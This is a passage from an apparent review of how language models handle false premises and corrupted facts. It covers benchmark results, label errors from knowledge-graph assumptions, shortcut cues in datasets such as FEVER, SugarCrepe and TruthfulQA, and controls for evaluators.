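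### What search and reasoning change

Web search cut the share of false premises that Gemini 3 Flash missed on Syn-QA² from 24% to 11%, without making it reject more true ones. Search made almost no difference on Cancer-Myth, a set of patient-style questions based on common misconceptions about cancer, which a language model wrote and doctors checked. Gemini missed 69% of the false premises in that set without search and 68% with it.

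One reason may be that these questions don't state the false claim outright. For example, one question mentions a nephew with retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, and asks about guide dogs for children blinded by it. This seems to imply that the nephew will go blind, and a search for guide dogs is unlikely to find a page that corrects this. In Syn-QA², the false claim contains two names, and searching for both should quickly show that something is wrong.

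Models rarely accept a simple corrupted fact when their task is to check it and they have the right evidence. In *Beyond Questions*, a judge that looked up evidence for each triple accepted 91.5% of 7,479 true triples from Wikipedia and only 2.2% of 3,065 triples with a false object. However, the false objects came from other entities with the same relation and weren't chosen to be close to the truth.

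More evidence doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini four passages from Wikipedia with each statement, it rejected slightly more false statements (95.0% instead of 92.3%) but accepted fewer true ones (67.7% instead of 74.0%). When it also reasoned before answering, it accepted only 53.0% of the true ones. The model may judge a fact false because the passages don't mention it. Wang and colleagues suggest that web search worked better because it could find more relevant pages.

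Reasoning changed little when Gemini had no passages. It rejected 92.3% of false statements with or without reasoning, and its acceptance of true statements fell from 74.0% to 71.7% with reasoning.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, studied reasoning on a larger scale, with roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They varied how firmly the user believed each claim, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supported the claim with evidence. They did not create the false claims by changing one element. They tested six models from 2025 with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and then with more reasoning. The extra reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the most forceful requests,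 they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

Some of the improvement was just a greater tendency to call claims false. When Qwen3 8B reasoned, its accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on true ones fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead improved mostly on true claims, from 70.4% to 82.8%, while its accuracy on false ones rose only from 71.6% to 73.2%.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which a reasoning model had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt while reasoning, but it usually went on to make small errors as it gathered supporting evidence and built a confident answer on them. About 12% of the failures involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. A model that writes a persuasive article on request may not have accepted the claim, but the article will still mislead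 readers who trust it.

### Finding people in photographs

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *KnowDR-REC*, altered all four elements of a tuple, but tested models that process images. Each item pairs a photograph of at least four people with a description that identifies one of them by facts rather than appearance, such as "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the tuples from each description and rewrote the description with one element changed. People then checked that the new description fitted nobody in the photograph. In a second kind of negative item, an unaltered description is paired with an unrelated photograph.

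Jin and colleagues asked about these items in two ways. When asked to locate the person by drawing a box, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a box around someone for 79.3% of the negative items. When asked whether the person was in the picture, it answered correctly for 82.0% of an equal mix of positive and negative items. Even if all its mistakes were on negative items, it would have accepted only 36% of them, less than half as many as when it had to draw a box.

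The gap was even wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drew a box for 97.1% of negative items but answered 79.4% of the direct questions correctly. The 16 models drew boxes for between 52.5% and 100% of negative items. Fifteen of them also answered the direct questions, with accuracy ranging from 47.0% to 82.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and only the two Gemini models and Grok-2 Vision scored above 61%.

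A box is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a "yes", because an instruction to locate someone implies that the person is there, and the model may be marking its best guess. Most people, asked to point out the man in the blue tie, would likewise point to the only man wearing a tie, even if the tie were green.

All the models did worse on altered descriptions than on unrelated photographs, whether the altered element was an entity, a relation or a time. The overall figures combine both kinds of negative item, so they probably understate how often models accept a description with one wrong element.

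Many models also marked the person the original description identified. When Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus drew a box for a negative item, it marked that person 59.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for true descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 1.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that models such as Qwen-VL-Plus have memorized links between people and pictures.

A description with one wrong element still fits the original person better than anyone else in the picture, so choosing that person may be sensible. Some models may also pick whoever is most prominent. Two models do not appear to have used the text carefully. GroundingGPT marked the original person 49.6% of the time for both true and altered descriptions, and SPHINX-v2-1k did so more often for altered descriptions (56.2%) than for true ones (38.1%).

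The task also tests both knowledge and vision, so a model can fail because it doesn't know the fact, doesn't recognize the face, or can't place the box. Given true descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right person 89.1% of the time but located them correctly only 21.9% of the time.

More recent models have trouble with false premises about pictures too. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models ordinary and misleading questions about 1,800 photographs. Questions that required outside knowledge were the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash answered 79.2% of the ordinary ones correctly but 27.6% of the misleading ones. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the figures were 60.4% and 11.9%. The older GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the misleading questions, with 18.8%.

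Gemini 3 Flash clearly corrected 76% of the false premises in Syn-QA², so the low figure here can't be due only to a general tendency to agree with users. The model first has to recognize what is in the picture, and if it is uncertain, it may accept the user's claim. The test also didn't check whether the model knew the correct facts, so some of these failures may be due to missing knowledge.

### Elements and combinations of facts

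None of these tests shows which element of a text statement is hardest for current models. KG-FPQ changes only objects and Syn-QA² changes only entities, while KnowDR-REC covers all four elements but depends on vision. FactBench also changes every element, but it tests a program that searches the web. For dates, the best evidence is still the test by Ammar Khodja and colleagues, which even the top model mostly failed.

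Models that answer correctly about single facts may still fail when a question combines two. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, argue that questions taken directly from stored facts are often too easy. Their program, Drowzee, uses logical rules to derive new facts from facts collected from sources such as Wikipedia. In one example, a model correctly answers that Haruki Murakami has never won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that Bob Dylan has. But it answers yes when asked whether the two men ever won the same award, and adds that Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2017.

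The rules can also handle time. The television series *Ben 10* first ran from 2005 to 2008, so the statement that it aired within three years of 2000 is false. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, gave the correct dates, which were enough to reject the statement, but then said that they fell between 2001 and 2003.

Across nine models, error rates ranged from 24.7% to 59.8% on questions that didn't involve time and from 16.7% to 39.2% on questions that did. These ranges don't support the researchers' description of models as especially prone to errors about time. They also don't show that questions about time are easier, because the two groups contain different questions.

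Drowzee's questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, so an evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer which one failed. Asking about each underlying fact separately would help. If a model gets both facts right but combines them incorrectly, the problem is more likely to be reasoning.

### When the error should stay

Sometimes a model should leave a false statement as it is. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If the model corrects this in the summary without saying so, the teacher won't see the student's mistake.

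Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, measured how often models make silent corrections. They took 1,000 texts from Wikipedia and replaced names of people, places and other entities in two ways. In one, GPT-4o suggested a false name of the same type and a similar length. In the other, a program added random noise to the list of numbers that represents the name in an older language model, then chose the word whose numbers were closest to the result. The models then summarized or rephrased the texts, or answered questions about them. The researchers counted a silent correction when the output contained the original name and not the false one.

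When GPT-4o summarized texts altered by the noise method, it silently corrected 5.35% of the false names. GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often. Llama 3.1 8B made such corrections about twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers attribute these differences to larger models having learned more facts, which gives them more to correct. The same knowledge helps a model reject a corrupted fact in a true-or-false test.

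GPT-4o was much more likely to correct a false name near the start of a text. It corrected 11.81% of those in the first quarter, 2.35% of those in the middle half and 0.97% of those in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that models attend more to the beginning of a text, or that Wikipedia articles put their main points there.

Another likely reason is that summaries leave out most of the later names. The percentages appear to include names that the summary never mentioned, which a model had no chance to correct. If so, models silently corrected more than 5.35% of the names that did appear in a summary.

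Often the most useful response would be to keep the error and point it out. Counting names can't reliably identify such responses, because a summary that contains both names may either flag the error or confuse the two people. GPT-4.1 rated a sample of these summaries. Its own outputs were the most likely to correct the error, while other models were more likely to blend the two people.

A short instruction to use only the given text roughly halved silent corrections by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A similar instruction in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* had no such benefit, probably because models that only had to put triples into words seldom corrected them anyway. Summarizing gives a model more freedom to reword and select, and so more chances to replace facts in the text with its own knowledge.

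## When is a corrupted fact still true?

Replacing one element of a true fact doesn't always make it false. For example, changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" in "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" leaves the sentence true because she won both prizes. The same change would make it false if the sentence included the year, 1911. Test builders catch some of these cases by checking altered facts against the knowledge graph, but they miss true facts that the graph leaves out.

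### What a missing fact means

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from a database is false, whereas under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. Under the local closed-world assumption, the database is complete only for particular combinations of subject and relation. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, describe a common version in which the list of a subject's values for a relation counts as complete once it has at least one entry.

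Their running example is a small database about Marie Curie. It gives her birthplace as Warsaw and her citizenship as Polish, and lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal. It has no entries for her children. The table shows the labels that four statements missing from the database would get under each assumption.

| Statement | Closed world | Local version | Open world | In fact |
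|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Paris | False | False | Unknown | False |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | False | False | Unknown | True |
| Curie was a citizen of France | False | False | Unknown | True |
| Curie was the mother of Irène | False | Unknown | Unknown | True |

The open-world assumption leads to no errors here because it never labels anything false, but for the same reason it can't be used to generate corrupted facts. The local closed-world assumption works for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but fails for awards and citizenships, because a person can have several.

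Many builders accept the open-world assumption in principle but label their items using the closed-world assumption. Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, tests a classifier that turns each triple into a sentence before classifying it as true or false. To make false triples, Cui randomly changed an entity or a relation in triples from FB15k, an extract of Freebase, and dropped any result that was already in the graph. Cui warns that absence from a graph does not prove that a statement is false, but still has to score the classifier against these labels.

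One triple labeled false lists Buenos Aires as a release region for the horror film *The Grudge*. The classifier gave it a score of 0.9998 out of 1, which counts as an error. The score was probably unfounded, since the sentence the classifier had generated was about an unrelated song. But the film was released worldwide and very likely played in Buenos Aires, so the label is right only if a city can't be a release region.

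### How an altered fact stays true

Most causes of accidentally true statements can be illustrated with Curie.

| Original | Altered version | Why it is still true |
|---|---|---|
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics | She won both |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Curie was nominated for the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Every winner is also a nominee |
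| Curie was a citizen of Poland | Curie was a citizen of France | She held more than one citizenship |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Curie was born in the Russian Empire | Warsaw belonged to it in 1867 |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Curie was born in Paris | Pierre, Irène and Ève Curie were born there |

Checking the graph won't show that a corrupted fact about a nomination is true if the graph records wins but not nominations. One method in the software by d'Amato and colleagues assumes that any two entities have only one relation. If a graph links Curie to the physics prize by "was nominated for", the method treats "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" as false.

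Facts about which places contain others cause trouble because knowledge graphs rarely list every level of containment. In *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked a model what England contains. Its first three answers were Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland, all correct. The automatic scoring accepted only Pontefract, ranked 14th, because the graph did not list the others as places in England.

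The problem in the last row of the table arises when the fact is written as a sentence. A graph gives each person a separate identifier, including Marie and Pierre Curie, but the sentence has only the name "Curie", which fits four people. Full names reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it, since many people share those too.

Some corrupted facts become true after the evaluator has written them. Suppose 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The statement "The Nobel Prize in Physics has had 221 winners" is false, but it becomes true if three new people share the next prize.

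Other statements may have no correct label. Razniewski and colleagues note that Albert Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count. Even with awards, it is unclear whether to count a school prize or one that the winner refused.

*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion (2023)* shows how uncertain statements can end up with a firm label. Crowdworkers and the researchers rated 350 statements that a model had predicted and that were missing from Wikidata as "true", "plausible", "unknown", "implausible" or "false". The two groups agreed on 69% of them. Merging the five labels into two raised agreement to 94%, but "unknown" then counted as false. In a test built on such labels, a model would lose points for accepting statements that nobody had refuted.

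*Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by keeping "unknown" as a separate label in its test of graph models. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) reports that the models in that test had trouble telling unknown statements from false ones.

### How often it happens

Published rates of corrupted facts that are still true are mostly too low, because researchers count only the true statements already in their datasets. *Efficient, Simple and Automated Negative Sampling for Knowledge Graph Embedding (2020)* reports that fewer than 0.03% of the triples it stored as false were true. Those triples came from WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, and the count included only facts that the researchers had held back for testing. Any true statement missing from the dataset still counted as false.

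Corrupted facts are true more often when the replacements are more plausible. *HaSa (2023)* compared random replacements with ones that a model rated as likely, on WN18RR and on FB15k-237, another extract of Freebase. The likely replacements produced far more true statements.

Suppose Curie received 37 awards, a figure Razniewski and colleagues use for illustration, and a graph lists only two. If the graph has 15,000 entities, a random replacement has a 0.23% chance of being one of the 35 missing awards. If the evaluator avoids absurd sentences by drawing only from the graph's 500 awards, the chance rises to 7%.

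Using a model's own top answers as replacements is riskier still. When Lv and colleagues scored their best model automatically, its first answer was marked right 23.0% of the time on Wikidata facts and 26.1% on Freebase facts. When people checked a sample by hand, the figures were 47.5% and 62.5%. This implies that about a third of the "wrong" first answers on Wikidata facts, and half of those on Freebase facts, were true. The estimate is rough, and holds only if the hand check also skipped answers already in the graph. An evaluator who used such answers as corrupted facts without reading them would label many true facts as false.

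### What builders do about it

Limiting replacements to the same type prevents some of these errors, since an empire can't then replace a city. But it makes the corrupted fact more likely to be true when a relation has many correct values, as with Curie's awards.

Using only relations with a single correct value removes most of the risk but excludes awards, occupations and languages. An alternative is to predict which lists are complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that uses clues such as the length of the subject's Wikipedia page and whether the list has stopped growing. It achieved F1 scores of at least 0.9 for nine of the ten relations tested, but did poorly at predicting whether a graph listed all of a person's spouses.

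Some relations have several correct values on only one side. "Marie Curie is the mother of Irène" stays true if Ève replaces Irène, but becomes false if any other woman replaces Marie. *Bringing Light Into the Dark (2020)*, a comparison of graph models, describes a training method that uses this difference to decide which side to replace, so fewer of the corrupted triples are accidentally true. Evaluators could do the same when they build tests.

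A contradiction filter, like the one in FACTOR, compares the new sentence with the original and doesn't depend on what the graph contains. It should discard the sentence about Curie's physics prize, because winning one prize doesn't rule out winning the other. But it could misclassify "born in the Russian Empire" as contradicting "born in Warsaw" if it doesn't account for the fact that Warsaw was part of the empire when Curie was born.

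Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, combined a type limit with human review when testing SHARP, a program in which a language model searches a knowledge graph and the web before judging a triple. They drew three sets of 1,000 triples from each of two benchmarks, FB15K-237 and Wikidata5M-Ind. In half of them, they replaced the subject or object with another entity of the same type, then read the altered triples and removed any that evidence could still support. They don't report how many they removed, so we can't estimate from their work how often replacements under the type limit alone produce true statements.

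SHARP judged 87.1% of the triples correctly on FB15K-237 and 93.6% on Wikidata5M-Ind. Ma and colleagues warn that old labels can conflict with current evidence, so these figures don't measure "timeless factual correctness". They sorted the errors in one set from each benchmark and attributed 11 of 128 errors on FB15K-237 and 5 of 63 on Wikidata5M-Ind to conflicts between the graph's labels and outside sources.

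Items labeled true can also be wrong. One such triple puts the American football player Dat Nguyen on the Texas A&M team of 1930–1939. SHARP found that Nguyen was born in 1975 and rejected the triple, which counted as an error.

Human review also depends on the instructions annotators receive. Safavi and Koutra told theirs to choose "false" if they could find no reliable support for a claim. If a person was mainly known for singing, annotators had to label the occupation "guitarist" false even if the person played the guitar. A language model could reasonably label the same statement true. The outside annotators who agreed with 89.5% of the labels had followed the same instructions, so their agreement can't show whether those instructions caused true statements to be labeled false.

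### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the "false" items is actually true. If the model accepts these items at its true acceptance rate, *H*, and the others at its false acceptance rate, *F*, then:

$$\text{measured false acceptance rate} = (1-e)F + eH$$

The table uses *e* = 5%.

| *F* | *H* | Measured rate | Part due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 33.25% | 14% |
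| 10% | 95% | 14.25% | 33% |
| 2% | 95% | 6.65% | 71% |
| 0% | 100% | 5.00% | 100% |

Wrong labels have little effect on the measured rate for a model that accepts 30% of false statements, but they more than triple it for a model that accepts 2%, and they make a perfect model appear to accept one false statement in 20. In FACTOR's Wikipedia set, 2.4% of the supposedly false sentences turned out not to be false. Even with *e* that low, wrong labels would account for more than half of the false statements that the model in the third row appears to accept.

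Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model with *F* = 1% and *H* = 99% is better on both measures than one with *F* = 1.5% and *H* = 80%. But when *e* is 5%, the first model's measured false acceptance rate is 5.9% and the second's is 5.4%, because the second rejects more of the accidentally true statements.

An evaluator who knows *e* can solve the equation for *F*, but a small error in *e* can change the result substantially. If the measured rate is 6.65% and *H* is 95%, *F* is 3.9% when *e* is 3% and zero when *e* is 7%. An estimate of *e* from 100 checked items could easily be off by four percentage points. The formula also assumes that models recognize accidentally true statements as often as other true ones, which is doubtful if the facts missing from a graph are mostly obscure.

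Tests that rank possible answers can also count true answers as wrong. Yang and colleagues asked a graph model which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test listed only two correct answers, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked four other sports above them, all of which had also been in the games. The model's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by each correct answer's rank, was 20%. It rose to 82% when the researchers added the missing answers.

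They also derived how this score depends on the model's strength *ℓ*, the share of correct answers that it recognizes. If a question has *N* correct answers and a share *β* of them is missing from the test, the expected score is approximately:

$$\frac{\ln \ell + \ln \beta + \ln(N+2) + 0.577}{\beta(N+1)}$$

With 20 correct answers, half of them missing, a model that recognizes half of the answers would score about 0.22, and one that recognizes all of them would score about 0.28. Doubling the share of answers recognized therefore adds only about 0.06, which chance variation could hide in a small test. The derivation assumes that which answers are missing is unrelated to which ones the model knows.

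Lv and colleagues argue that the distortion is worse for language models than for graph models, because language models have learned facts from text that are missing from the graph. When answers about Wikidata facts were scored automatically, the graph model TuckER got 18.3% of first answers right and the language model KG-BERT got 11.9%. After the hand check, TuckER's clear lead was gone and KG-BERT was slightly ahead, at 35.5% to 33.0%. KG-BERT's lead may be due to chance, since all the hand-checked figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests samples of only about 200 answers.

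As models improve, the items they get "wrong" become a good place to look for bad labels. In a set of 1,000 supposedly false statements, the model in the third row of the table would accept about 67, of which about 48 would be true. Evaluators could find those 48 by rereading only the 67 accepted items. They should also check a sample of the items that every model rejected. Otherwise, any true statements among them will stay in the test, and models will keep earning points for rejecting them.

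## Can a model pass the test without knowing the facts?

A model can often pass the test without knowing the facts. Even when every label is right, the false sentences may differ from the true ones in ways unrelated to the facts. The table lists five cues that could lead a model to reject a sentence without knowing the truth.

| Cue | Example | Why it looks false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Marie Curie was born in the Stanley Cup | A birthplace has to be a place |
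| Unusual pairing | Marie Curie was born in Ulm | The two names seldom appear together |
| Awkward grammar | Marie Curie was born in Polish city | Published text rarely contains such errors |
| The rewriting model's habits | Marie Curie was in fact born in the historic French city of Paris | The true sentences are shorter and plainer |
| Contradiction | The couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009 | Nobody divorces before marrying |

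A fluent model can use most of these cues the first time it sees the test. For example, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) reports that models tend to answer with a place when the wording calls for one, so a trophy in that position will look wrong. The rewriting model's habits, such as a certain length or tone, help only if the tested model has learned to associate them with false sentences, perhaps from similar labeled examples.

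### Early measurements: FEVER and SugarCrepe

The best-known early measurements used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset from 2018. Each claim comes with evidence, and a system has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Annotators wrote the false claims by altering true ones.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early Google language model, to classify claims without seeing any evidence. It got 61.7% right, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 33.3%. The annotators' phrasing was a strong clue. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" and 90% of those containing "yet to" were labelled "refuted".

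BERT had also learned facts from Wikipedia, so Schuster and colleagues checked how much world knowledge contributed. They trained another classifier twice, and it scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from ordinary text and 54.1% with random ones. Most of its advantage over chance (33.3%) therefore didn't depend on prior knowledge. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reported that a stronger model, RoBERTa, could tell supported claims from refuted ones 79.1% of the time from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

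To remove the cues, Schuster and colleagues wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each of 239 original pairs. They combined the old and new texts into 956 pairs in which every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model can't work out the label from the claim alone. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones. Some of the new evidence is invented, such as a passage in which Aristotle never visits Athens, so part of the drop may come from BERT relying on facts it had already learned instead of the evidence.

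Models can also do well on tests that use altered image captions without seeing the images. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined older tests in which a model has to pick the correct caption for a picture over false ones such as "The grass is eating the horse." It compared 17 CLIP models, which match pictures with text, with two text-only models, one that checks grammar and one that rates plausibility. On nine of ten tasks, at least one text-only model beat every CLIP model.

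Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement test of 7,512 items. ChatGPT wrote more natural false captions, and people removed any that still fitted the picture. The researchers then scored the captions for plausibility and grammar. For each item they kept in which the true caption led by certain margins, they kept another in which it trailed by the same margins. This brought both text-only models down to about 50%.

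Training also helped much less on the new test. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on captions with one replaced element, instead of ordinary captions, raised its score on the older kind of replacement from 77.1% to 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's replacements, the same training raised it only from 84.8% to 88.3%. The model had apparently learned mostly to recognize badly made captions.

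But SugarCrepe had balanced its items against only two text-only models. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other models without showing them the pictures. The best chose the right caption 82.4% of the time, while a CLIP model that did see the pictures scored 72.9%.

Even LLaMA 2 13B, a general language model with no special training for the task, scored 70.9% by choosing the caption with the higher total probability. Caption length explains much of this score, because some false captions are the true one with an object added. On those items LLaMA scored 92.0%, but only 16.3% when Udandarao and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length. An evaluator who reported only the adjusted score could easily miss that length can give away the answer.

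### Shortcuts in newer hallucination tests

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in 14 text benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on six features: the number of words, their average length, the share of distinct words, the number of negations, whether the text opens with a negation, and the frequency of hedges such as "probably". For question-and-answer tests, they gave the classifier only the answer, not the question.

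| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Strongest cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 94.4% | 0.973 | Length |
| MedHallu | 74.2% | 0.821 | Length and others |
| TruthfulQA | 68.9% | 0.715 | Negation |
| FEVER | 54.8% | 0.578 | Not reported |
| VitaminC | 58.3% | 0.550 | Length, weakly |

In HaluEval QA, a set of correct answers and hallucinated ones written by ChatGPT, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so the true answer often denies something. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of its true answers and none of its false ones. (VitaminC, another fact-checking set, has unequal numbers of true and false claims, so its AUROC is more informative than its accuracy.)

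These figures show that the cues exist, but not that chatbots use them. Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the problem, which cut the set from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 language models changed only slightly more than it typically did when the researchers removed pairs at random. If some of those models had relied heavily on negation and others had not, the ranking would probably have changed more.

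The danger is greater for systems trained on such data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize true answers from models' internal states, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers were longer and had more negations and hedges. After training on all of TruthfulQA, a classifier using Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on the reduced set raised its accuracy to 45.0%.

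The same problem affects tests of programs that detect hallucinations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, many of which use a model's internal states. On HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the hallucinated and correct answers had an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, where models wrote their answers freely, no method scored above 0.57.

Two trained classifiers still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu also treat as a set of freely written answers. But Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 items come directly from HaluEval QA, and their six features score 0.971 on those items. The two classifiers may therefore have relied partly on length too.

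*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the hallucinated answers models produce on their own also tend to be longer, so the length difference isn't always a product of how a test was built. It also found that length alone often detects these answers as well as more complex methods do. Length may be a useful warning sign in practice, but a detector that relies on it doesn't check whether the answer is true.

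### When a falsehood looks true

Association can also mislead a model by making a false sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris" look true. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model's training text makes it likely. A model that imitates that text more closely may be more likely to repeat the falsehood. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of how the things those words name are related.

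In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by inventing 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with a probability that the researchers varied, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small models on some of the people and tried to detect the models' false answers about the others. As the link between surname and attribute grew stronger, every type of detector did worse, including those that used the model's confidence. The models had learned a pattern that was usually right, so they applied it confidently to people who weren't in their training data.

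Larger models, including GPT-5, showed a similar trend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They were more confident when the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This trend alone is weak evidence, because answers that often appear with the question's subject may also be right more often. The evidence from two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, is stronger. Most methods of detecting errors did barely better than chance on the answers that shared the most articles with the names in the question.

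Rare names can have the opposite effect and make a true sentence look false. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often names appeared in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model family. They then tested the models on facts that mean the same in either order, such as marriages. For 1,005 couples with one very common name and one rare name, the 32-billion-parameter model recognized 70.9% of marriages when the common name came first and 45.0% when the rare one did. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

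These percentages would probably be lower for a single question, because the researchers tried up to 36 combinations of names and counted one "yes" as success. They also asked only about true facts, so any tendency to agree would raise the rates. Neither problem explains the effect of order, since the researchers tested both orders the same way.

### Controls

The simplest control is a baseline that uses only the wording. Evaluators can hide the evidence in FEVER and the picture in SugarCrepe, but a sentence about Curie's birthplace contains the whole fact, leaving nothing separate to hide. A large language model may judge the sentence correctly because it has learned the fact. The baseline therefore has to be too simple to store facts, like the classifier with six features. The evaluator should also put both members of a matched pair in either the baseline's training data or its test data.

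A low score from such a baseline doesn't show that the test is free of cues. The six features get only 54.8% on FEVER, while RoBERTa gets 79.1% from the same kind of claims. RoBERTa uses some mixture of knowledge and phrases such as "failed to", which the features ignore. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) looks for cues in FEVER-style evidence as well as in the claims.

Using the same model to write the true and false sentences removes the difference between human and machine style, but may leave other differences. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a true and a false answer to each of 131 questions, and told it to ignore length, negation and hedging. Classifiers using only the six features still picked the true answer in 58.9% to 67.9% of pairs, depending on which TruthfulQA items they had trained on. This may be because Claude was told to make one answer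 true and the other false. It would be safer to choose the replacement first, then have the model reword both sentences without telling it which is true.

Each replacement should be the same type as the original and about as common. Otherwise, a model could do well just by favoring famous names.

Invented entities show what a model does when it has no relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, mixed true and false statements with ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and let models choose "true", "false" or neither. The 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, tended to overuse one label, and Qwen 2.5 14B overused "false". An evaluator could replace the names in both sentences of each matched pair with invented ones. If the model still prefers the wording of the originally true sentences, something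 other than the fact distinguishes them from the false ones. The invented names need to be chosen carefully, because a name like Petrov still suggests that the person is Russian.

### A swap with two people

A balanced swap uses each value equally often in true and false sentences. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and Albert Einstein in Ulm, so exchanging their birthplaces gives two false sentences. The table shows the results of judging all four sentences, true and false, by two rules that require no knowledge of birthplaces.

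| Sentence | Label | Accept if it mentions Warsaw | Accept if the names often appear together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | True | Accept | Accept |
| Albert Einstein was born in Ulm | True | Reject | Accept |
| Marie Curie was born in Ulm | False | Reject | Reject |
| Albert Einstein was born in Warsaw | False | Accept | Reject |
| Correct | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

No single name indicates whether a sentence is true, and the true and false sentences have the same total length. This prevents the kind of imbalance that *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found in a test about distances in pictures, where books were the closer object in 60 of 64 questions.

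Balancing the sentences does not control for how often two names appear together. Texts about Curie often mention Warsaw and rarely mention Ulm, so a model can get all four sentences right by association. Swapping Curie's birthplace with that of her daughter Irène, who was born in Paris, makes the test harder. Association then favors the false sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris", although it probably still helps the model reject "Irène Joliot-Curie was born in Warsaw". Ideally, each person would be strongly associated with the other's birthplace, but such pairs of facts are hard to find.

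A model can also do well on a balanced swap by relying on fame. Suppose a famous person was born in a famous city and an obscure person in an obscure town. A model that accepts a sentence only when both names are famous will accept one true sentence and reject the other three, getting three of the four right. Choosing people and places of similar fame prevents this. So does making the model choose between the two birthplaces for each person, because a model that always prefers the famous city will be right about one person and wrong about the other.

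### Memorized items and new facts

A model may pass the test because it has memorized the test's sentences and labels, not because it knows facts such as Curie's birth in Warsaw. This can happen when a published test ends up in training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite earlier work showing that some tests may have ended up there, and they built new sets from databases of places, drugs and words to reduce the risk. Namjoo and colleagues warn that removing items from TruthfulQA doesn't help, since a model that has memorized the full set has also memorized the remaining items.

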